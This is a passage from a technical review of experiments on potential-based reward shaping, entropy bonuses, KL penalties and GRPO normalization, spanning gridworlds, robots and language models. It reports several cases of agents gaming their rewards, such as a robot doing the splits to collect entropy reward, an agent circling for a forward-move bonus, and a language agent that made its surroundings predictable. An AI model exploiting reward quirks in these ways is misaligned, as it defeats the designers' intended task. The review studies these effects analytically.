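Small simulated tasks give experimenters control they can't get with a large model. In a grid, an experimenter can compute the optimal policy exactly, change only the shaping term, and repeat the run from many random starts. If the results then differ between conditions by more than chance, the shaping term caused the difference. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to language models, which start from a policy whose behaviour is already mostly formed. Most of the studies below also measured only how fast the agent learned or how much reward it earned, not how it behaved.

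### The 1999 gridworlds

Ng, Harada and Russell tested potential-based shaping on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. As Klassen describes the task, each move had a reward of −1 and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. From most cells, a random move is as likely to bring the agent closer to the goal as to take it further away, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per move. Ng and his co-authors therefore estimated each cell's value as minus its distance to the goal in grid moves, divided by 0.8.

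The experiment compared learning without shaping to learning with an estimate of each state's value, or half that estimate, as the potential. With the full potential, the shaped reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for a move one cell closer to the goal and −2.25 for a move one cell away. With half the potential, the rewards are −0.375 and −1.625. If the agent's action-value estimates start at 0, only the agent with the full potential prefers a good move to untried ones after making it once.

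In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags collected. The potential also depended on this number, rising with each flag by about a fifth of the estimated length of the task. A third arm of the experiment used a more finely tuned estimate.

Shaping sped up learning in these experiments. Klassen shows the learning curves but doesn't give the number of runs, and such curves can't show which of the many equally short routes an agent settled on. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, say that the 1999 paper did little to analyse which shaping rewards speed up learning and which slow it down.

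### The same potential with different starting estimates

Müller and Kudenko show that an agent's initial Q-values can determine whether it learns quickly with a given potential. Their agent used Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner and 0 for every other move. The potential was V\*, the true optimal value of each cell. The experimental conditions differed only in the initial value assigned to every entry in the Q table. With 0, the agent converged fast, though its performance took much longer to settle. With −1 or 1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. In a fourth condition, it converged fast and its performance was also stable. The paper prints the initial value for this condition as 0.01 but describes it as pessimistic, so it was presumably −0.01.

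The first-update condition explains both failures, since the best moves have a shaped reward of 0 when V\* is the potential. If γ is 0.95, as in the paper's other grid experiments, and every estimate starts at 1, the first update lowers the estimate of even a best move by 0.005, so the agent has to try about 2,500 pairs of cells and moves. If the estimates start at −1, the first update raises the estimate of any move with a shaped reward above −0.05. More than 14 moves from the goal, this includes a step directly away from it, because V\* is small and nearly flat there. The agent starts 48 moves away, so for most of the journey it tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

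Müller and Kudenko then shifted a distance-based potential to match the starting estimates, with five training runs per setting and 250,000 steps. On the same grid, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy. When estimates start at 1, that shift adds just 0.05 to each ordinary reward.

On a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per move, some runs converged very quickly, but others never learned the task. If the estimates start at 0, the matching shift adds 1 to each ordinary reward but 20 to the last reward of an episode, because the potential must be 0 at the end. Episodes stopped after 250 moves, so an agent could receive the 20 in whatever cell it occupied when time ran out. In the failed runs, the agent kept going back to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. Its table doesn't include the time, so the reward caused by the time limit raised its estimates for that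 cell.

The agent clearly learned this behaviour because of the shaping term. Müller and Kudenko expect that random exploration would correct it with unlimited training, but 250,000 steps were not enough.

They also trained DQN agents on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step. The potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. Agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster and better than unshaped ones, while those with a positive shift dropped the pole almost at once. A likely reason is that, with γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step but 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.

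In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to leave, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down each time it reverses direction. Only shifts of 0 and 1 led to reliable success, and 1 was better. For both tasks, the paper reports episode lengths but not how the agents moved.

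### A running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) came closer to observing behaviour in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, where they trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at a commanded speed and turn at a commanded rate. The policy controlled ten leg joints, 100 times per second. The baseline reward included up to 10 per step for matching the speed and up to 5 for matching the turning rate, along with auxiliary penalties for jerky movements, high torques and strained joints, and a penalty of 100 if the robot fell or collided with itself.

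The shaping used three measures of posture: how upright the body was, how close its height was to 0.60 metres, and how straight and symmetrical the legs were. Direct shaping added these scores to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping added only the change in them. Each of the three experimental conditions had ten PPO runs of 1,000 iterations, with 4,096 simulated robots per run. Jeon and colleagues tuned the shaping weights separately for the two kinds of shaping, so the shaped conditions differ in their weights as well as in the form of shaping.

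| | Baseline | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return on the baseline reward | Middle | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Variance between the ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Legs | Tended to turn inward | Straight | Straight |
| Average body height | Not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

The returns were similar, and the potential-based arm learned only slightly faster. Its variance was about half that of the others, but this could be chance. With ten runs per arm, one variance must be about four times the other for a standard test to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

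Jeon and colleagues think that turning the legs inward made the robot more stable sideways, which helped it avoid falling early in training, and that the gait then persisted. It did not perform well under the baseline reward in the end, because the baseline robots often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues identified the gait by watching the policies and don't say how many of the ten runs showed it.

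The robot's straight legs could come from a changed optimum rather than from the shaping term's effect on what a finite run learned. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with a matched discount, so they set γ = 1 in the shaping term while PPO kept 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up strict policy invariance. By the remainder formula, the robot received an extra 0.01 × Φ on every step, which is a small direct reward for good posture.

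The uprightness and height scores are at most 1 each and the leg score at most 4, all with a weight of 1, so the extra reward is at most 0.06 per step, compared with 15 for matching the commands. If both legs turn inward by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and the scale parameter is 0.5, the leg score falls by about 0.33 and the extra reward by 0.0033 per step, or about 0.02% of the reward for matching the commands. In the direct arm, the same turn reduces the reward by the full 0.33 on every step.

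A reward this small is unlikely to have straightened the robot's legs in 1,000 iterations. An effect on early learning is more probable, because the potential-based term itself gives a reward of 0.33 as soon as the robot straightens its legs, and a critic that has not yet learned the potential does not cancel that reward.

The estimate assumes that the code scales all rewards alike, which the paper doesn't specify. If the code multiplied the baseline rewards by the control timestep of 0.01 seconds but not the shaping term, the extra reward could reach 0.06, compared with 0.15 for matching the commands. That could easily change the optimal gait. An additional experimental condition with the baseline reward plus 0.01 × Φ, and no other shaping, would show the leftover's effect alone.

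The confound doesn't affect the simpler causal claim that adding the posture term, in either form, removed a gait that otherwise tended to appear. It remains unclear whether the term did so by changing the optimal policy or the path of learning.

Jeon and colleagues found that during training, the direct shaping rewards quickly rose to their maximum, while the potential-based rewards stayed centred on zero. They take this as a sign that the potential-based terms lose influence over the policy, and offer it as further evidence for invariance. But the observation doesn't show how much influence these terms had, because with γ = 1 all the potentials except the first and last cancel, so the average over a long episode is close to zero for any policy, including a bad one.

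The body heights are similarly hard to interpret. The robot stayed within half a centimetre of the target height with direct shaping, but ran about 4 centimetres above it with potential-based shaping. This fits the idea that direct shaping affects the final policy more strongly. Without a height for the baseline, however, it is impossible to tell whether the potential affected height.

A test of the weights supports the practical case for potentials more clearly. Jeon and colleagues added one posture term at a time to the baseline reward and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Returns changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping. High weights on direct shaping made the robot maintain its posture at the expense of the task, especially when the term rewarded an upright body, because a running robot has to lean and sway. This is roughly what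 we would expect from the theorem, since increasing the weight on a proper potential does not change the optimal policy.

### Potentials from vision-language and language models

Recent studies have used pretrained models to supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a small vision-language model two images of a simulated robot arm at work and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a network to predict the model's answers and rescale its output to between 0 and 0.9 to get the potential. Whenever the network changes, they recompute the stored shaping rewards.

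The experiments covered seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five runs per condition. One condition used only the base reward of 1 for each step with the object in its goal position, and many of its runs never found the goal and earned nothing. The other conditions added a reward written by human designers, the output of a learned preference network used directly as a reward, or a potential-based version of that output. Potential-based shaping improved on the base reward in every task, though only slightly in the two where the model's answers were no better than chance. Using the network's output directly worked about as well as potential-based shaping in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others.

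The potential-based reward did better in this comparison, but the direct reward may have done worse partly because it was larger. The agent receives the direct reward on every step, while the discounted shaping rewards from a potential between 0 and 0.9 can never add up to more than 0.9. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the policy-invariance guarantee.

A further test on opening a door, with 20 runs per setting, replaced the model with a simulated judge that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task. They tended to start more slowly than unshaped agents but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even though its guidance was wrong. All these results are returns on the base reward, so they don't show whether the arm opened the door differently under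 different potentials.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score as the potential. The model splits a task into subgoals and rates how close the agent is to the current one. They claim that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. To check this, they compared all four policies in a three-state task under four potentials, and the best policy was the same each time.

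However, the check keeps the final state's potential when it should be set to 0. With a potential of 1 everywhere, proper shaping would lower the best value from 0.9 to −0.1, but the paper reports 0.71. With a potential of −10 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, the same error makes finishing worth −7.2 and waiting forever worth −1, so the best policy changes.

The full algorithm has a second problem. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives the score for the old subgoal, but the next deduction uses the score for the new one. With γ = 1 and a potential equal to the score, an agent that goes from 0 to 1 on the first subgoal and starts the second at 0 keeps the 1. That 1 is an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal, so the guarantee of policy invariance no longer holds. The paper's training experiment doesn't test either problem, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping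 off to save computation.

For a description of learned behaviour, we have to look at a study of shaping without potentials. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions as code for PPO agents, mostly with ten random seeds per arm. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward action. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

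With γ = 0.99, moving forward forever is worth 2.0 under this bonus, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Circling includes some turns and so earns less than 2.0, but it may still have been close to optimal for the reward the agent received, in which case more training would not have helped. The bonus is a very plausible cause of the circling, as it was for the simulated bicycle. Agents without any shaping succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so a reader who saw just the two success rates might conclude that the bonus did almost nothing.

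Wang and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on which shaping function the language model wrote. In the same task, the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between generated functions and 0.3 between training seeds. When they trained every function with every seed, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance (interval 66% to 100%). Training a single generated function with ten seeds would therefore measure that function's success rate precisely but give almost no information about model-written shaping in general.

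## Experiments that vary the entropy bonus or the KL penalty

Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the optimal policy that a run should reach. It also affects how fast the policy changes during training and which actions the agent tries. When two runs of ordinary length behave differently, either effect could be the reason. Control tasks are the best place to start because some are small enough that we can calculate the optimal policy for each run.

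### Entropy as a reward and entropy in the update

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) compared three versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*. All three favour randomness in the current step. SAC also counts the policy's entropy at later steps as reward, SACLite leaves out this entropy reward, and SACZero keeps it but subtracts its running average. They kept everything else the same and ran each version with nine random seeds.

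Their smallest task is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly ever finished the task, for the following reasons:

1. At first the agent picks its number uniformly. The entropy of this choice is log 2, or about 0.69, so it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step.
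2. The bonus outweighs the cost of 0.05, so every further step brings a gain of 0.09. With γ = 0.99, staying in the chain for ever is worth about 9.
3. To move right reliably, the agent has to keep to the top tenth of the range. The entropy of a uniform choice there is log 0.2 = −1.61 (entropy can be negative for continuous choices), so each step costs 0.32 on top of the 0.05.
4. At the right end, both the cost and the bonus stop. The critic therefore learns that finishing is worth much less than staying.

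SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. When SAC adjusted α during training, it also reached a perfect success rate, but later. In a version of the chain that never ends, all three did equally well, which supports the explanation that the entropy reward discouraged the agent from ending the episode.

The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to walk forward. Falling incurred a penalty of 100 and ended the episode. After about 1 million steps of training with SAC, the robot began doing the splits on the ground, which let it collect entropy rewards until the time limit. The entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million steps as α fell, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. By then the behaviour earned almost no reward of any kind, so looking only at the rewards at that point would not reveal its cause.

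Yu and colleagues also compared the versions on a wide range of standard tasks. SAC did much worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks and three of eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite. The two were about equal on four running and hopping tasks. These results leave little practical reason to count later entropy as reward. In a navigation test with an obstacle that was absent in training, SACLite scored 9.68 and SAC 9.46. This weakens the argument that counting later entropy makes policies robust, but a single task can't refute it.

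### Tasks that need precise actions

SAC's failure on the chain depended on when the episode ended. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task where SAC settles on the worse of two options even though both take the same number of steps. Half of the first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad state. In the good state, a tenth of the actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

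With α = 1, the good state is worth 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent must keep to a narrow range of actions there. The bad state is worth −1 + log 2 = −0.31, because the agent can act at random. The optimal policy for the combined reward therefore goes to the bad state 57% of the time, but in the experiment SAC went there in almost every episode. Its policy was a bell curve, whose single peak can't cover the two halves separately, and training centred that peak on the bad half. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good state.

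Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC and PPO on more realistic tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its track, SAC drove on and steered further away, while PPO braked and steered back. SAC did better on three other tasks. In one of these, PPO, which ran without the entropy bonus, got stuck in front of a wall it had to go around and ended far from the best policy for the base reward.

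SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy. A comparison within SAC isolates the entropy reward better. Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic without entropy, and used its values in states where the two critics disagreed strongly. The table gives the returns, with standard deviations:

| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC, α adjusted during training | SAC with the second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
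| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Drone | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopping robot | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The second critic improved the average on both tasks where SAC had struggled, as the explanation predicts. But if these figures also come from five seeds, neither improvement over α = 0.2 is statistically significant. The constructed task is stronger evidence that entropy can change the final policy, because its optimum is known exactly.

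### A different end point or a slower run

Two comparisons help to show whether a KL penalty changes where training ends or only slows it down. The first is to train for a long time with and without the penalty. If the two runs level off at different rewards and different distances from the reference model, they probably have different end points, although a run can also level off because it has stopped exploring. The second is to stop the unpenalised run early, when its KL divergence from the reference model matches the penalised run's, and compare the two models. If they behave alike, the penalty has only slowed training down.

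Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the second kind of comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and scored the results with a larger network that stood in for people's judgement. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the larger network's scores rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the larger network's scores at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

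A KL penalty can change both the policy that training converges to and how fast the agent learns. In simulated control tasks, *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best performance, and varied only how much its actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. Narrowing the reference policy also moves the optimum of the penalized objective closer to that policy, so the poor returns don't show which effect was larger.

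In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, and with 0 as a comparison. They rewarded correct final answers and used the initial model as the reference. In the configurations that trained stably, Qwen2.5-7B did better with lower β.

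The formula for the optimum shows how much of this could come from the end point. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β):

| β | Factor on the odds | Optimal accuracy on a question the reference model gets right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost exactly 100% |

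At β = 1, the penalty would limit accuracy however long the run lasted. The optima on such a question are practically the same at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, so any difference in accuracy between those settings comes from the speed of learning or from chance. On very hard questions, the optima can differ greatly. If the reference model gets an answer right once in a million attempts, the optimal accuracy is about 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

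### How the code estimates the penalty

These calculations assume that the code applies the penalty correctly. Computing the KL divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so implementations estimate it from the tokens the model samples. The K1 estimator is log(π/π_ref) for each token. The K3 estimator is r − 1 − log r, where r is π_ref/π. Both equal the true KL divergence on average, and K3 varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient, which can be wrong even when the average is right. The gradient also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

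The hedging example makes the difference visible. The reference model hedges in 90% of its answers, and the trained model now hedges in only 10%. A KL penalty should push it back towards hedging. The table shows the average push on the log-odds of hedging, divided by β, beside what happened in the training runs:

| Estimator and position | Push towards hedging | Runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
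| K1 in the reward | 0.40 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.40 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.80 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward pushes the wrong way in this example because it heavily penalizes any token whose probability has changed a lot in either direction, including the hedges that have become too rare. This may help explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the high bias and variance of this configuration.

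Putting K3 in the loss is common because GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, popularised it. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, rather than the usual reverse one. The reverse divergence averages over what the trained model produces, and the forward divergence averages over what the reference model produces. In the hedging example, at β = 0.5, the model ends up hedging 41% of the time, compared with 55% under the intended penalty. At β = 0.1, it hedges 9% of the time, compared with less than 0.1%. Someone who calculated the optimum from the reported β would conclude that something other than the penalty caused the 9% hedging rate.

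With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward led to better final models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics but 4% on the sciences.

### Dropping the penalty and resetting the reference model

Even if lower values of β give better results, removing the KL penalty altogether can cause problems in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that an earlier version of it produced. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable at β = 0.005 with the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss.

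At β = 0.005, the intended penalty has almost no effect on the optimal accuracy, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(200). The penalty must therefore have helped by changing the path of training. So a term can determine whether a finite run succeeds even when it barely affects the best attainable reward.

Another option is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current one from time to time. Shah and colleagues cite Bartoldson and co-authors (2025) for the finding that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. The formula for the optimum suggests that this is because, with resets, the penalty only slows the model's movement away from the original reference instead of limiting it. In the hedging example at β = 0.5, the first optimum has 55% hedging. If training reaches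 each optimum before the reference is reset, the next optimum has 14%, and the one after that 2%.

A reset also makes the final model harder to interpret. The last reference model already contains the effects of earlier training, so comparing the final model with it shows only what changed since the last reset. To find out what the whole run changed, one has to compare the final model with the initial model.

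### Why training narrows a model's answers

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen even if training works perfectly, because the optimal policy itself can favour a narrow range of answers. One reason is that small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is low. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The other reason is that answers with equal rewards keep their probability ratio from the reference model at every β, like the polite and curt answers in the earlier example.

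GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy gives rare but good answers slightly more reward. If the reference model uses one correct method three times as often as another, adding β log 3 to the rarer method's reward makes the two equally likely at the optimum. At β = 0.1, this bonus is only 0.11. The researchers report that the remedy increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

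*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that KL penalties and entropy bonuses prevent collapse. This seems to contradict the other paper, but the two papers mean different things by collapse. The proof in *Adversarial Training* shows that any action with a nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability. An answer with a probability of one in 22,000 will still hardly ever appear.

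A more serious objection is that answers can become less varied without any KL penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its answers and by method B in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 60%. Both methods earn the same reward, so every mixture of them is optimal. Suppose also that the model is a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in small steps. At first, A's score rises three times as fast as B's, because the model uses A three times as often. By the time 90% of answers are correct, A is 8 times as common as B, and at 99% it is 24 times as common.

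*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-return objective and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes no longer gain more than rare ones. In the example with two methods, this account differs from GX-Chen and colleagues' about a long run with a small KL penalty. Expected return alone drives the ratio far above 3 to 1, but the optimum with the penalty is exactly 3 to 1, so the ratio should eventually come back down. If training stops early, the model may be much narrower than the optimum.

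Several papers instead attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the reverse divergence produced a single style of solution, while those trained with the forward divergence produced several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reverse divergence and adds that an entropy bonus isn't enough to prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that changing the direction of the penalty changes the optimum but doesn't guarantee a diverse one. In their experiments, both directions failed without the adjusted rewards.

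The two sides may be partly right about different cases. If the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it, only the shape of that optimum matters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse divergence specifically under misspecification, when the network can't represent its target. SAC's bell curve is a simple example because it can have only one peak. The optimum gave the two halves 43% and 57%, but the policy put nearly all its probability on one side.

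More diversity also doesn't always improve performance. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse divergence gave better results on a small Qwen model, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the forward divergence much better, but it derived its reference from the current policy by a rule of thumb, and the reverse penalty made the model imitate this imperfect reference too closely.

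Trying to keep a model's answers varied can have side effects. In *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the advantages according to the entropy of the answers to each question, instead of adding an entropy bonus. On one of their two models, their method averaged 54.2 across benchmarks, compared with 51.5 and 51.8 for two other methods of controlling entropy. They also found that raising entropy too aggressively where a model is already confident may make it shorten its answers drastically. Someone who saw only the short answers might suspect that the reward included a length penalty.

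### Traits kept from the reference model

In the example with two methods, the reward treats A and B alike. With a KL penalty and a low β, the optimal policy gets almost every answer right and keeps the reference model's 3 to 1 ratio of A to B, so it uses A in 75% of its answers, up from 30% before training. The base reward trained the model to be correct, and the preference for A over B came from the reference model, though the increase makes it look as if the model learned that preference from the base reward.

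Counting only correct answers helps to separate these effects. A's share of them was 75% before training and is still 75% at the optimum. If the share has risen to 96%, as in the run without a penalty at 99% accuracy, training has strengthened the preference for A. But this could be because A was sampled more often and therefore reinforced more often, rather than because it earned a higher reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training with a reverse KL penalty systematically neglects rare answers even when they are correct, so a method's absence after training is not evidence that the reward discouraged it.

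A trait can also survive without a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning can change the kind of answer the model is currently producing while leaving its other behaviour largely untouched. A trait's survival after training therefore doesn't show that the penalty preserved it.

A more direct test is to repeat the run with the same base reward but start from a model that prefers B to A, and use that model as the reference too. If both methods earn the same reward, the trained model should still prefer B. If it prefers A instead, the reward, or some other part of training that both runs share, must favour A.

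## Experiments on shaping rewards under group normalization in language models

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. If the training code scores whole answers, this comparison cancels a true potential-based shaping term. But the comparison can also give a difference of a hundredth of a point between two failed answers as much influence on training as the difference between success and failure.

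### The GRPO advantage

For a group of G answers with total rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Â_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives this formula and explains that ε is a small constant for numerical stability. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

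Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and one answer in a group of four is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

Subtracting the mean is usually harmless. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that it reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update, provided that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the average update, because it gives each prompt a weight that depends on the sampled answers. Training then no longer follows the gradient of the original objective (*Controlling Sharpening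 in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the division multiplies each deviation from the mean by about 3, compared with 2 in an evenly split group. The practitioners' book *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticises GRPO for giving this extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong.

Popular variants treat the standard deviation differently. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

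### Why shaping a whole answer has no effect

With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the end, the shaping rewards over an answer add up to −Φ(start). All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts their rewards and the group mean by the same amount. The standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. For example, if the prompt has a potential of 0.4, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

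In GRPO, a correct potential-based term on whole answers leaves the updates unchanged for every sampled group, not just on average. In PPO, shaping affects the updates until the critic has learned the potential, but GRPO has no critic. The term therefore cannot speed up learning in GRPO, however good the potential is.

A designer has to depart from these conditions to get any benefit from such a term. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, deliberately keeps the potential of the final state, so a failed attempt that made more progress earns a higher reward than one that made less. The paper acknowledges that this gives up policy invariance, but setting the final potential to zero would give all failed attempts the same reward again.

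A mismatched discount also prevents the cancellation. If the shaping term uses γ = 0.99 but the code adds up the rewards without discounting, each intermediate state subtracts 0.01 × Φ from the answer's total reward. For a 500-token answer with an average potential of 0.5, this subtracts about 2.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

Even with γ = 1 and a final potential of 0, shaping can affect training if the code scores each step separately. Suppose two attempts both fail after two steps. In the first, the potential goes from 0 to 0.8 and back to 0, and in the second, from 0 to 0.2 and back. The shaping rewards in each attempt sum to 0, so scoring whole attempts gives no update. But if the code normalizes the four step rewards together, they change from 0.8, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.2 to 1.37, −1.37, 0.34 and −0.34. If training then updates each step using only its own normalized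 reward, it strongly reinforces the move to the state with potential 0.8, even though that attempt failed.

*SocialRL* (2026) describes a method that normalizes the rewards of all turns in a group together. If the code then adds up the normalized rewards and all attempts have the same number of turns, the shaping terms cancel again in the sum, although they still affect the standard deviation. The effect of shaping therefore depends on how the code combines the step rewards as well as how it normalizes them.

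### How a tiny reward gets a full-size advantage

Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and an auxiliary reward gives them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.0187, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers. The wrong answer with the highest auxiliary reward therefore gets almost the largest advantage possible.

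Multiplying the auxiliary reward by ten multiplies both the deviations and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages do not change. The table compares this with a group where the fourth answer is correct and earns 1 more:

| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| All wrong, coefficient × 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
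| Fourth correct | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 1.06 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.56, 1.73 |
| Fourth correct, coefficient × 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.6 | −0.74, −0.57, −0.41, 1.72 |

When one answer is correct, the small auxiliary reward hardly matters, and a larger coefficient gives it more influence. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same contrast. The coefficient approximately cancels if all answers earn the same main reward and the auxiliary rewards differ by much more than ε, but generally does not cancel otherwise. Halving the coefficient to be safe therefore changes almost nothing in the groups where the auxiliary reward has the most influence.

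Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. *Tev* gives the example of a 5% success rate and groups of 16, for which this probability is 44%.

### An agent that learned to make its surroundings predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this effect in language models that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The study has 74 training arms, a few of them unfinished, and Wang registered predictions before the runs ended. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing, and each group contained four attempts.

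At each step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a rule scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The added reward was λ times the change in this score since the previous step, where λ was usually 0.1. At that value, the added rewards sum to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

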